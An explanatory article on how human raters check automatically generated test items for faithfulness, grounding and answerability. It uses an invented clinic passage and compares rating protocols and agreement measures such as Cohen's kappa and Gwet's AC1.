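# Human checks of faithfulness and grounding in automatically generated test items

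## What does it mean for a generated test item to be faithful to its source?

Researchers use tests to find out what a language model can do, and each test is made up of items. An item is one question or scenario together with its answer key (the answer that counts as correct) and sometimes a quotation that supports that answer. People used to write nearly all items by hand. Language models now write them by the thousand, usually from a source, which may be a document, a passage from one, or a written specification of how a model should behave. These items may not match their sources, so before anyone relies on the scores, human raters read some or all of the items beside their sources and judge whether each one matches.

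### How models write test items, and why

Most pipelines follow a pattern that *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings* (Filice, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) calls "generate then filter". A program splits the documents into passages, or "chunks". A language model takes one passage at a time and writes a question, an answer and, in many versions, the exact words of the passage that should support the answer. Filters then discard bad candidates. A last step removes duplicates, since a model given overlapping passages tends to repeat questions.

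The crudest filter compares the quotation with the passage as strings of characters and drops the item if the two do not match closely, as *YourBench* (2025) does with documents that users supply. Other filters rely on a language model's judgement. For *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026), a pair of medical tests on maternal and newborn care, a model kept a passage only if it judged that a clinician could answer a specific question from that passage alone. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test on professional documents that run to hundreds of pages, also gives a model the question without any document and drops the item if the model can answer it. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) used a model to check whether each question had only one answer.

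Removing duplicates takes some judgement because two questions with different wording can test the same thing. The pipeline in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) gives the generating model the questions it has already produced for a chapter and instructs it to avoid new ones that can be solved with the same mental steps. A program then converts each question and its answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and deletes items whose embeddings are too close together.

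Cost is the most obvious reason for working this way. Do and colleagues generated 1,838 questions from Wikipedia articles in 16 hours for about $18, or about a cent each. Writing questions by hand for *XL-DocBench* would have meant paying experts to read hundreds or thousands of pages before drafting any. Another reason is the need for questions on specialised subjects. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* had no search logs or question bank for its medical guidelines, and Filice and colleagues needed questions for two private government collections.

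Test items can also leak. Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data for new models, and a high score may then reflect memory. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software-repair tasks that engineers had screened by hand. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce, for some of these tasks, either the original human fix or details of the problem statement word for word. New items based on recent documents avoid this problem until someone publishes them.

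Automation does not guarantee quality. Of the 3,550 candidates that the *XL-DocBench* pipeline produced, only 2,104 (59.3%) passed expert verification. Typical faults included questions answerable from general knowledge, ambiguous evidence, pointless arithmetic and references to the pipeline's internal structure.

### One passage, four items

The faults are easier to keep apart with an example. Here is an invented passage:

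> The Alder Street clinic keeps unopened insulin in a refrigerator and may use it until the date on the label. Once a nurse opens a vial, the clinic may keep it for 28 days. In March the clinic threw away 14 vials because a power cut had warmed the refrigerator overnight. The pharmacist now checks the temperature every morning.

Suppose a model writes these four items from it:

| Item | Question | Answer key | Quotation |
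|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many vials of insulin did the clinic throw away in March? | 14 | "In March the clinic threw away 14 vials of insulin." |
| 2 | Which organ in the human body produces insulin? | The pancreas | "The Alder Street clinic keeps unopened insulin in a refrigerator" |
| 3 | How long may the clinic keep a vial of insulin? | 28 days | "Once a nurse opens a vial, the clinic may keep it for 28 days." |
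| 4 | Why did the clinic throw away insulin in March? | A power cut had warmed the refrigerator | "In March the clinic threw away 14 vials of insulin." |

Item 1 is sound. Each of the others has a defect, meaning a fault that makes an item fail the criteria. The answer to item 2 is true, but the passage doesn't mention organs. Item 3 has two defensible answers, because an opened vial lasts 28 days and an unopened one until the date on its label. Item 4 has the right answer and a genuine quotation, but the quotation leaves out the cause, the power cut, which is in the next sentence of the passage.

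### Faithful, grounded, answerable and true

An item is *faithful* if the source supports everything its question and key state. The term draws heavily on research on automatic summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to mark every part of a one-sentence news summary that the article did not support. Most of the unsupported material was new information rather than a garbled version of the article's content, and over 90% of that new information was wrong. The rest was true, as when one model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016 although the article never mentioned the year.

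Item 2 is the same kind of case. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions in a summary, where background knowledge can help the reader. A reading test needs a stricter standard, since a model could answer item 2 without reading the passage.

An item can also be faithful to its source but factually false. If the clinic miscounted and really threw away 15 vials, the key to item 1 would be false, but the item would still be faithful. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes, however, that some researchers treat the source as the standard of fact, in which case "factual" and "faithful" mean the same thing.

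An answer is *grounded* if an identifiable part of the source gives sufficient evidence for it. If the item includes a quotation, the quotation must be that part. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a part P supports a statement s by asking whether an ordinary hearer would agree that "According to P, s". A hearer would agree that, according to the sentence about March, the clinic threw away 14 vials, so item 1 passes. A hearer would not agree that, according to the same sentence, a power cut was to blame. The same ten words support the first answer but not the second, yet a filter that only matches strings would accept the quotation for both. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) cites audits that found the same problem in chatbots, where fluent answers often carried citations that did not support them.

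Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of the "according to" test and treat the reliability of the source as a separate matter. The test allows inference. In one of their examples, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, which together support the claim that he was 25 when it came out. A harder example lists the running times of three films, and the statement gives the total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is easy, but the reader has to know that those three films make up the trilogy, so two careful raters could disagree about whether the passage supports the statement.

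A question is *answerable* if the source alone settles it and it has only one correct answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced a reading test based on the first condition. Crowdworkers wrote over 50,000 questions that looked answerable but had no answer in the paragraph, and a system had to recognize this and abstain. Such a question is a good test item if its key is "no answer", but it is defective if the key supplies an answer.

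Item 3 fails the second half, but not every question with several answers does. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) defines a question as ambiguous if some of its valid answers cannot be correct together under a single reading. "Capital of Georgia" is ambiguous because the answer could be Tbilisi or Atlanta, depending on which Georgia is meant. A request for advice on organising a desk is not ambiguous, because its many answers are compatible. Ambiguity is common in established tests too. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) found it in over half the questions in NQ-Open, a standard question-answering benchmark. An item can also be ambiguous when its key is correct, so the audit rubric for *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean evaluation of language models, has one criterion for whether the key is correct and another for whether a second option is correct as well.

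Answerability also depends on how much text the tested model must search. When the model is given the source passage, it is clear which clinic item 1 means. The same question may have a hundred answers if the model must search the reports of a hundred clinics. *TeleEmbedBench* (2026), a search test for telecommunications documents, lists this among the usual failures of generated questions, some of which are too broad to distinguish their own passage from its neighbours.

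A question can have any of these faults and still read well. In *QGEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2024), raters scored 3,000 questions on seven qualities. One passage mentioned a Taoist text that bore the name of Töregene Khatun, Ögedei's wife. A model was given her name as the answer and generated a question about which Mongol ruler's name was on the text. Raters gave the question full marks for fluency and clarity, but the lowest mark for consistency with the passage. Across the models, the weak points were writing questions that the passage could answer and that fitted the given answer.

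A *valid* item meets all the stated criteria, and the validity rate is the share of items that do, so the rate depends on what the criteria are. Do and colleagues required a well-formed question that needed every part of the underlying fact and had a correct, unique answer, and 189 of 200 sampled items (94.5%) passed. For *XL-DocBench*, where the rate was 59.3%, experts also had to locate the exact supporting pages in very long documents. Because the criteria differ, these rates don't show which pipeline is better. Papers also differ in what they mean by "validity". *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for text that is grammatical and structurally well formed. All four insulin items meet that standard, but only one is valid by the definitions given here.

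| Item | Faithful | Grounded in its quotation | Answerable | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | On one reading | On one reading | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

### Judging the item and judging the answer

Judging an item is different from judging whether a tested model later answers it correctly. People confuse the two partly because the same kind of tool does both jobs. An *automatic grader* is a program, usually a language model, that judges items as a rater would. Papers often call it an LLM judge, but they also use that name for a program that scores a tested model's answers. Do and colleagues used a language model to check that each question had a unique answer, and later used two language models to label the tested systems' answers correct, incorrect or not attempted. Evidence that a program scores answers well is only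 weak evidence that it judges items well.

The distinction matters most when the key is wrong. A scoring program normally judges the tested model's answer only by comparing it with the key. Suppose a model reads item 3 and correctly replies that the clinic may keep an unopened vial until the date on its label. The key is "28 days", so the program records the answer as the model's error. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, notes that a model can also gain credit by matching a wrong key. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), this is why items with no stable best answer may be tolerable as training data, where noise averages out, but make poor test items.

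In coding tests the "key" is a set of automated checks, which go wrong in the same way. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models did not consistently solve, and found that 35.5% had checks so narrow that they rejected working solutions. One task's checks required a function name that the task description never gave. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

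In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to identify the causes of errors blamed on models in six physics benchmarks. The physicists first checked the question and its reference answer, and judged the model's answer only if both were sound. Of 308 errors, 194 came from defective items, 95 from scoring programs that rejected correct answers, and 19 from the model. One scoring program rejected P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as (√6/18)P, which is the same quantity.

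Those proportions are not defect rates for whole benchmarks, because on four of the six, the experts saw only questions on which all of the model's attempts had been marked wrong. Incorrect answer keys are concentrated among such questions. The faults are also not limited to generated items, since human experts wrote the questions in several of these benchmarks.

Automatic graders can also work well in that audit's order, examining the item before the answer. *From Small to Large* (2026) had the language model Claude Opus 5.5 examine 612 medical questions with their choices and keys, without showing it any tested model's answers. On 94 questions, all twelve tested models missed the key and at least eight chose the same non-key answer. For 59 of these, the grader's objection to the item held up on a second look. Clinicians have not yet ruled on those keys, and until they do, the answers count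 as errors for all twelve models.

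## What do human raters look at, and what are they asked?

A rater's verdict on an item depends on what the rater can see and how the instructions are worded. In the clinic example, a rater asked to check the quotation will reject item 4, while one asked only to judge the question will accept it. *YourBench* describes its checks in enough detail that a reader can follow them from the generating model's output to the final verdict.

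### A program checks the quotations first

The generating model receives a short summary of the whole document along with the passage. Before any person sees an item, the string-matching program compares each of its quotations with every stretch of text in the passage and keeps the best score:

score = 100 × 2M / (length of the quotation + length of the stretch)

Lengths are in characters, and M is the number of characters that the two strings share in the same order. An exact copy scores 100. If an item has several quotations, the program averages their scores and drops the item unless the average is above a threshold. The paper gives the threshold as 0.85, which has to mean 85 on this scale.

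The quotations for items 2 and 3 of the clinic example are exact copies, so they score 100. Items 1 and 4 share a quotation of 51 characters. Its first 40 characters match the passage, but it then has "of insulin" where the passage has "because a power cut". Its best score is 100 × 80/91, or about 88. All four items pass, although three are defective.

An appendix gives a slightly different formula, in which M is the longest unbroken match and the stretch of passage must be at least as long as the quotation. With this formula, the quotation in items 1 and 4 scores 100 × 80/102, or about 78, and fails. The program would throw out item 1, the only sound item, along with item 4, and keep items 2 and 3. Both formulas are reasonable measures of copying, but they don't measure support.

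Because the scores are averaged, an item can also pass with a quotation that may be largely invented. For example, three exact quotations and a fourth that scores only 45 give a passing average of 86.

### What the YourBench raters saw

*YourBench* used 26 models to generate questions from documents published after 1 March 2025, including government, legal, medical and sports texts. A stratified sample of 2,000 questions covered every generating model, subject area, difficulty level and question type. Three of 20 trained annotators, assigned at random, rated each question, giving 6,000 ratings in total, or about 300 per annotator.

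The annotators saw the passage, the summary of the document, the question, the model's answer and its quotations. The main text of the paper names four criteria:

- Clarity: the question is grammatical and unambiguous.
- Contextual answerability: the passage and summary settle the question without outside knowledge or unwarranted assumptions.
- Sensibility: the question is reasonable and coherent, given the document.
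- Citation answerability: the paper doesn't define this, but it presumably means that the quotations support the answer.

The appendix describing the annotators' task lists only the first three. The published examples suggest that annotators did look at the quotations, at least sometimes. One question asked how many children a woman in a news story had. The model correctly answered "four" but quoted the next sentence, about her positive outlook. The verdict was "invalid", with the explanation that the citation pointed to the wrong part of the text.

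Another example, by contrast, received the verdict "valid", with no reason given. The question was how a man's actions in stopping an armed robbery had affected the community's view of him and its sense of security. The model answered that he had become a local hero and that people felt safer. It quoted two remarks by a shop owner, that the man treated "all the girls" like his sisters and that the owner would be there whenever the man needed him. Neither remark mentions the robbery or anyone's safety.

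None of the four criteria covers whether the answer is correct. A question can be clear, answerable and sensible and still be paired with a wrong answer. Some annotators evidently checked anyway, since one item, about a daycare bill in Idaho, was rejected partly because its answer was factually inaccurate according to the text. But a team that wants raters to check the answer should ask them to, because some will otherwise apply only the listed criteria.

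An item counted as valid if a majority approved it, but the result can depend on what people vote on. Suppose each of three raters thinks an item fails a different criterion. The item fails by three votes to none if they vote on it as a whole, but passes if they vote on each criterion separately, because every criterion passes by two votes to one. The appendix describes a single valid-or-invalid label from each annotator, which avoids this problem, but the label alone doesn't show which criterion the item failed.

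### An 85% average, and what it rewards

On average, annotators judged about 85% of the questions valid. These questions had already passed the filters, so roughly one in seven had a fault that string matching didn't catch. Agreement among the annotators was fairly high (Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure, was 0.71).

The rate varied with the generating model. The top three were o3 mini at 0.96, Gemma 3 27B at 0.93 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.91. Each model contributed only about 77 questions on average, so gaps of two or three points mean little. The overall average of 85% is also less precise than it looks. Qwen2.5 32B ranked eleventh with 0.81, so if the ranking covers all 26 models, the fifteen below it would all need to score about 0.81 to produce that average.

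A model can also achieve a high validity rate by asking dull questions. *YourBench* gave each model a diversity score between 0 and 1, based on how far apart its questions' embeddings were and how evenly they spread across topics. The model with the highest validity, o3 mini, had the lowest diversity, at 0.26. The team suggests that it stuck to routine questions about easily identified facts. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest diversity, at 0.93, but somewhat lower validity. A model can do well on both measures, as DeepSeek V3 did by scoring 0.90 on each. But a team that picks its generator by validity alone may end up with a test full of names and dates, and the raters won't flag the problem because their criteria don't cover whether a question is worthwhile.

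### Other ways to set up the check

*PerHalluEval* (Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) is a Persian test of whether models can recognise wrong answers and unfaithful summaries. Three language models each wrote a deliberately wrong version of every correct answer or summary, and the team kept the version that GPT-4o rated most believable. Human raters then confirmed that this version was wrong, since an item is defective if its "wrong" answer is actually right.

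*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) introduced 406 questions on rules issued by India's securities regulator and central bank. A human expert wrote the questions, and a second person answered some of them without seeing the answer key. This check would work the same way on generated items.

In *DocHop-QA*, Park, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) generated 11,379 questions from biomedical articles. Most of the questions require evidence from more than one document. Raters scored items on scales instead of approving or rejecting them.

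| Study | Items that people checked | Raters | Task | What happened to failed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *YourBench* | 2,000, sampled in strata | 20 trained annotators, three per item | Approve or reject the item with the answer in view | The team reported the rate |
| Hosseini and colleagues | All 4,000 in each of two tasks | Three undergraduates, native speakers of Persian | Compare a wrong answer with the correct one | The team deleted them |
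| Pall | 180 of 406 | One second annotator | Answer the question without the key | Pall reported the agreement |
| Park and colleagues | 50 of 11,379 | 15 students | Score three qualities from 1 to 4 | The team reported agreement with automatic graders |

### Approving an answer or working it out afresh

Approving a key is quick, since the rater only has to read the question and answer, look for support in the source and decide. Seeing the key also lets the rater check the quotation. The weakness is that the rater already knows from the key where to look and what to find. The rater will also miss any error in material they have to take on trust.

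Hosseini and colleagues give an example that seems to show this. The question asks when Andi Gutmans and Zeev Suraski laid the foundations of PHP 3, a version of a programming language. The listed correct answer is 1995, and the deliberately wrong one is 1997. But the two men began the rewrite that became PHP 3 in 1997, while Rasmus Lerdorf first released PHP in 1995. Raters were told to compare the generated answer with a "gold standard correct version", so anyone who followed the instructions would call 1997 a hallucination. Eleven of the twelve tested models accepted 1997, probably correctly, but the paper counts this as a shared weakness in recalling numbers.

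If a rater who hasn't seen the key gives a different answer, then the key is wrong, the question is ambiguous, the source doesn't settle it, or the rater has made a mistake. Pall's second annotator saw only the passages and questions, in three rounds of 60, and matched the key on 86.1% of the 180 items, leaving 25 mismatches to explain.

Many of the mismatches may not be faults. Pall compared the answers with the same program that scores the tested models, which looks for identical text, closely overlapping words, the same set of numbers or the same yes or no. Eight of the mismatches were on numerical questions. Pall checked these by hand and found that each pair of answers was equivalent, differing only in things like units, currency symbols, date formats and the amount of working shown. Counting those eight as agreements raises the agreement rate to about 91%. Another seven mismatches were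 on questions about whether two passages contradict each other. Pall attributes these to long answers too, but reviewed only the numerical questions item by item, so some of the seven could be real disagreements.

The table shows the verdict each clinic item would receive under each protocol. The first two verdict columns use the *YourBench* criteria, with and without the criterion about quotations.

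| Item | Approve or reject, four criteria | Approve or reject, three criteria | Answer without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How many vials? | Valid | Valid | "14": match |
| 2. Which organ? | Invalid | Invalid | "The passage doesn't say": mismatch |
| 3. How long may a vial keep? | Invalid, if the rater notices the second answer | Invalid, if the rater notices the second answer | "28 days if opened, otherwise until the date on the label": mismatch, if a person compares the answers |
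| 4. Why did the clinic throw insulin away? | Invalid | Valid | "A power cut": match |

Approval has the advantage on item 4, because a person who answers afresh gets it right and never sees the bad quotation. With only three criteria, approval loses that advantage. The main text of *YourBench* and its appendix differ on the criteria, so whether this item counts as valid depends on which version is used.

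Item 3 is a reason to have raters answer the question without seeing the key. A rater who sees the key "28 days" beside a quotation that contains "28 days" has little reason to go back to the start of the passage, where the rule for unopened vials is. A rater without the key has to search the passage and is more likely to find both rules. But comparing that rater's answer with the key can still miss the ambiguity. Pall's program accepts close overlap in wording, using a measure that ignores extra words on one side. It would count the full answer in the table as agreement because that answer contains both words of the key.

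The defect in item 2 will be caught only if the second person answers from the passage alone. Almost any adult can answer "the pancreas" from memory, and that answer matches the key, so the defect would go unnoticed. The instructions therefore have to tell people to use only the passage, and the form has to let them say that the passage doesn't settle the question.

A team can combine the two methods by having each rater write an answer first and then showing them the key and quotation for approval. On the clinic items, this would give the rater a fair chance of finding all three defects. It takes longer per item and works best when answers are short. Park and colleagues had three experts with doctorates answer 50 questions whose reference answers run to several sentences. The experts' answers scored 58.6 out of 100 against the references on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of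 words that two texts share. Park and colleagues read this as a sign that a correct answer can take many forms. That is plausible, but someone would have to read the pairs of answers to check, because the score can't separate a different wording from a different conclusion.

### Yes or no, or a scale

A yes-or-no verdict produces a validity rate directly and forces the rater to decide. But it treats an item with one weak quotation the same as one that makes no sense.

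Scales record more detail. Park and colleagues asked for three scores from 1 to 4: whether the question is natural and plausible, whether each piece of evidence is relevant to it, and whether the evidence together makes a sufficient answer. For sufficiency, 4 means that the evidence covers every part of the question, 3 most of it, and 2 only some, while 1 means that it contributes nothing useful. This suits questions with several parts, where the usual fault is that half of the answer is missing. One of the team's worked examples asks about lung cancer and health disparities among Arab Americans, but all five pieces of evidence concern lung cancer. It scores 3 for plausibility and 2 for each of the others, which shows that the search for evidence failed.

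A scale moves the hard decision about whether an item is good enough from the rater to whoever chooses the cut-off. Another worked example asks how L-carnitine differs from black tea in protecting certain fats from oxidation. The evidence describes each substance separately and never compares them, and the item scores 3 for completeness. Park and colleagues summarise the quality of the whole dataset by reporting the share of items that a language model scored at 3 or above. An item like this one therefore counts as good, although a strict rater with a yes-or-no form could reasonably say that the evidence doesn't answer the question.

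The form also required a written comment with every low rating. Comments are useful because they distinguish faults that might get the same rating. The *YourBench* explanations separate a wrong answer from a right answer with the wrong quotation, which a team would fix in different parts of its pipeline. But if only low ratings need a comment, a tired rater can save effort by giving high ones. All three rejected examples in *YourBench* have a reason attached, but two of the three approved ones don't, including the item about the robbery. Asking raters to mark the supporting sentence whenever they approve an item would make approval take some effort too, and it might well have exposed those two quotations.

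### Who the raters are and what they know

None of these four studies describes its raters as crowd workers, who are usually anonymous people doing short tasks online. The raters' knowledge of the subject varies, and how much that matters depends on the task.

Pall also gave 60 of the harder questions to an adult with no background in finance or law. This person's answers matched the key on all 11 questions about interpreting a rule, but on only 9 of the 16 numerical ones. Some of those seven misses may again be differences of format. But if this person had been checking the benchmark, nearly half of the numerical items would have looked wrong, and someone with more knowledge would have had to review them. Non-experts can often tell whether a passage states something, but are much less reliable when they have to derive the answer themselves.

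The 15 students who scored the biomedical questions for Park and colleagues came from business, engineering and computer science, and none had a listed background in biomedicine. They could see whether a piece of evidence mentioned both things that a question compared, but it is harder for an outsider to judge whether a finding in genetics answers the question. The three experts who worked on the 50 questions afresh included specialists in biomedical engineering and medical science. They judged 84% of the questions answerable, which left about eight that even people who could follow the articles considered unanswerable.

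Experts can also miss faults, because they may fill a gap without noticing. A pharmacist reading item 3 might assume that the question means an opened vial, since that is the case where 28 days applies, and pass it as clear. A careful reader who knows nothing about insulin may be better at catching such faults. If the budget allows, it makes sense to have both kinds of rater check the same items.

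Raters may also know, or guess, where an item came from. *YourBench* compares 26 generating models, so a rater who expects more from a famous model could bias the comparison. The paper doesn't list the model's name among the things annotators could see, but it doesn't describe any deliberate blinding either. Hiding the name is easy, but raters might still recognise a model's style. Blinding matters less when every item comes from the same pipeline, because there is no ranking of generators to distort.

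Hosseini and colleagues' raters knew which of the two versions came from a model and that it was "potentially hallucinated". This was efficient because they had to find a difference and decide whether it mattered. Raters could instead see both versions unlabelled and in random order, and be asked which one the source supports. This would take longer, but they could then find that the supposedly correct version was wrong.

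### Checking a sample or everything, and what to do with the failures

Hosseini and colleagues checked every item, which let them remove individual bad ones. They kept an item only if at least two of its three raters agreed that the generated answer was hallucinated. With three ratings for each of 8,000 items, this took 24,000 judgements, four times as many as *YourBench* collected.

Their paper is inconsistent about how many items they started with. The sections on construction and validation give 4,000 for question answering and 4,000 for summaries, but the ethics statement can be read as 4,000 altogether. They must have started with more than 4,000, because they kept 7,746 (3,829 question-answering items and 3,917 summaries). If they started with 4,000 for each task, they deleted 171 question-answering items (keeping 95.7%) and 83 summaries (keeping 97.9%).

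Those percentages describe the pipeline's output before any deletions. The published set should be better, but nobody knows by how much, because any remaining faults are ones that at least two raters missed or the instructions didn't ask about. The PHP item could pass a check like this with any number of raters. Deletion can also change what a test measures. Raters are most likely to disagree about borderline items, so removing every disputed item may leave an easier test.

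Rating a sample costs less than rating every item and gives an estimate for the whole set, but it leaves nearly all of the defective items in place. The *YourBench* release contains more than 150,000 question-answer pairs. If 15% of those are invalid, as in the sample, over 22,000 items are faulty, and the raters identified only the few hundred in their sample of 2,000. The selection method also matters. Park and colleagues "carefully selected" 50 items to cover all eleven of their question types, which is a good way to see what kinds of fault occur but can't show how common they are in the other 11,329 items.

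Many teams do some of each. Besides the ratings, three of the *DocHop-QA* authors checked reference answers written by GPT-4.1 against the evidence, and removed items where the evidence didn't support the answer or wasn't sufficient for every part of the question. Authors know what their pipeline was meant to produce, which helps them spot malfunctions but also makes it easy to read an item as it was intended rather than as it was written. The *YourBench* team released its raters' verdicts with the dataset, so users can drop rated questions that failed, or read the reasons and disagree.

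## What does agreement between raters show?

*YourBench* reports an AC1 of 0.71 for agreement between its annotators, and Hosseini and colleagues report 0.89 and 0.91 on the same measure. Readers usually take such numbers as a sign of how far they can trust the verdicts. This is reasonable up to a point, because if two people work separately from the same instructions and keep reaching different verdicts, then one of them is often wrong or the instructions don't settle the question. But the number also depends on how agreement is calculated, and the same set of verdicts can score 0.23 on one measure and 0.89 on another.

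### Five measures and one example

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 items, with these results:

| | Rater B: valid | Rater B: invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: valid | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| Rater A: invalid | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which the raters gave the same verdict, here 90 out of 100, or 0.90. Its weakness is that two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither of them reads the items. The other measures try to correct for this, and most of them have the same form:

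coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The measures differ in how they estimate the agreement expected by chance, which nobody can observe. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that the word "chance" tends to obscure that this estimate comes from a model of how raters would assign verdicts if they had nothing real to agree about.

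The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced *Cohen's kappa* in "A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales" (1960). It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each rater kept their own approval rate but gave verdicts without regard to the items. Both raters in the example approve 93% of items, so they would both say "valid" 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8649 of the time and both say "invalid" 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049 of the time. The expected agreement is the sum, 0.8698. The observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698), or about 0.23.

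*Fleiss' kappa*, from Joseph Fleiss's "Measuring Nominal Scale Agreement Among Many Raters" (1971), works for any number of raters. The observed agreement on an item is the share of pairs of raters who agree, so a two-to-one split among three raters gives one third. Fleiss calculates the expected agreement as p² + (1 − p)², where p is the approval rate across all raters' verdicts. The two raters in the example have the same approval rate, so kappa is again 0.23.

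*Krippendorff's alpha*, which Klaus Krippendorff developed for the systematic coding of texts, is based on disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool will differ. The pool has 186 "valid" and 14 "invalid" verdicts, which gives 2 × 186 × 14 / (200 × 199) = 0.1309. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.1309, or about 0.24. In a simple case like this, alpha is always close to Fleiss' kappa. James (2026) recommends alpha in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, because it can handle missing ratings and, on a scale, can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement.

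In *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* (2026), two annotators scored the answers to 110 generated questions from 0 to 3 for correctness. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.47, although 98.2% of the answers scored at least 2, the threshold for an acceptable answer. Most of the disagreement was presumably about whether a good answer deserved 2 or 3, but the standard form of Fleiss' kappa penalises that as heavily as a disagreement between 0 and 3.

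*Gwet's AC1* defines chance agreement differently. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that raters are certain about some items and get those right, and that they flip a coin for the rest. An agreement is due to chance only if at least one rater flipped a coin. Such items end in agreement half the time, so the expected agreement is half the share of items that involved a coin flip. Gwet estimates this unknown share as 4p(1 − p), which equals 1 when half the verdicts are "valid" and approaches 0 as the verdicts become lopsided. The expected agreement is therefore 2p(1 − p), which in the example is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.1302. AC1 is then (0.90 − 0.1302) / (1 − 0.1302), or about 0.89.

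With more than two possible verdicts, the expected agreement for AC1 is the sum of p(1 − p) over all verdicts, divided by one less than the number of verdicts.

### Why the results differ so much

When both raters have the same approval rate, the gap between kappa and AC1 comes down to one number. Both can be written as 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by a yardstick:

kappa = 1 − 0.10/0.1302 = 0.23

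AC1 = 1 − 0.10/0.8698 = 0.89

Kappa compares the raters' disagreement rate with the rate that random verdicts would produce. Two people who each approve 93% of items at random would disagree on only 13% of them, so a disagreement rate of 10% looks poor. AC1 uses a baseline nearly seven times larger, so the same 10% looks small. If the verdicts were split evenly, both baselines would be 0.5 and both coefficients would be 0.80. The gap between the coefficients grows as the verdicts become more lopsided. Checks of generated items usually produce lopsided verdicts because the filters have already removed many of the bad items.

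Neither coefficient directly answers the practical question, which is whether the raters find the same faults. A simpler calculation does. Agreement on the "invalid" verdict is twice the number of items that both raters rejected, divided by the total number of rejections:

(2 × 2) / (7 + 7) = 0.29

When one rater rejects an item, the other also rejects it only two times in seven. When one approves an item, the other also approves it 95% of the time. Between them, the raters rejected twelve items, but they both rejected only two of these. Agreement on rejections matters more because the purpose of the check is to find defective items. Most of the 90 agreements are approvals, which a rater could give without reading anything.

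In *AfriEconQA*, Ajayi, Alaba and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate 4,138 questions from World Bank reports on African economies. Three evaluators compared 200 of the items with the source documents and labelled each answer correct, partial, incorrect or unanswerable. The evaluators agreed in 530 of 600 pairwise comparisons (88%), and AC1 was 0.88. The paper doesn't report a kappa, but because 92% of the individual labels were "correct", Fleiss' kappa would be about 0.2.

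By the paper's counts, all three evaluators gave the same label to 166 items, and a majority chose a label other than "correct" for nine items. Together with the 92% figure, these counts mean that all three chose the same unfavourable label for at most three items. The high AC1 therefore comes almost entirely from items that no evaluator objected to.

### The case for AC1 and the case against it

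Supporters of AC1 start from examples where kappa seems absurd. Gwet describes two raters who classify 125 people as having or not having some trait. They agree on 118, or 94.4%, but Scott's pi, the two-rater version of Fleiss' kappa, is −0.03, while AC1 is about 0.94. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test of language models against professional codes of ethics, reports a similar result. One label accounted for 98.2% of the ratings on a scale of task quality, and kappa was 0.000, although even the pair of annotators who agreed least gave the same label 94.9% of the time.

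AC1 also varies less than kappa from one sample to the next. Gwet simulated 500 studies in which two raters judged 100 cases, 95% of them positive, and each rater guessed 5% of the time. The standard deviation was about 0.16 for kappa and 0.03 for AC1. On average, kappa was 35% below the "true" reliability, while AC1 was less than 1% below it. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites later simulations that also found AC1 to be steadier when samples are small and verdicts are lopsided.

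The main criticism of AC1 comes from Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They show that 2p(1 − p), which Gwet calls chance agreement, is also the rate at which two independent raters with the same approval rate would disagree. So for a given level of raw agreement, AC1 rises as the verdicts become more lopsided. A correction for chance should make it fall, because lopsided verdicts make agreement by chance more likely.

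In one of their examples, two raters each approve 90% of cases but reject none of the same ones. They agree on 80% of cases, the lowest figure possible with those approval rates, and kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. The worked example has the same problem. Its raters got an AC1 of 0.89, but two people who approved 93% of items at random, without reading any of them, would average 0.85.

Vach and Gerke also object to the simulations, which define "true" reliability using Gwet's own model, where each verdict is either certain or a random guess. AC1 was therefore bound to come closer to that reliability than kappa.

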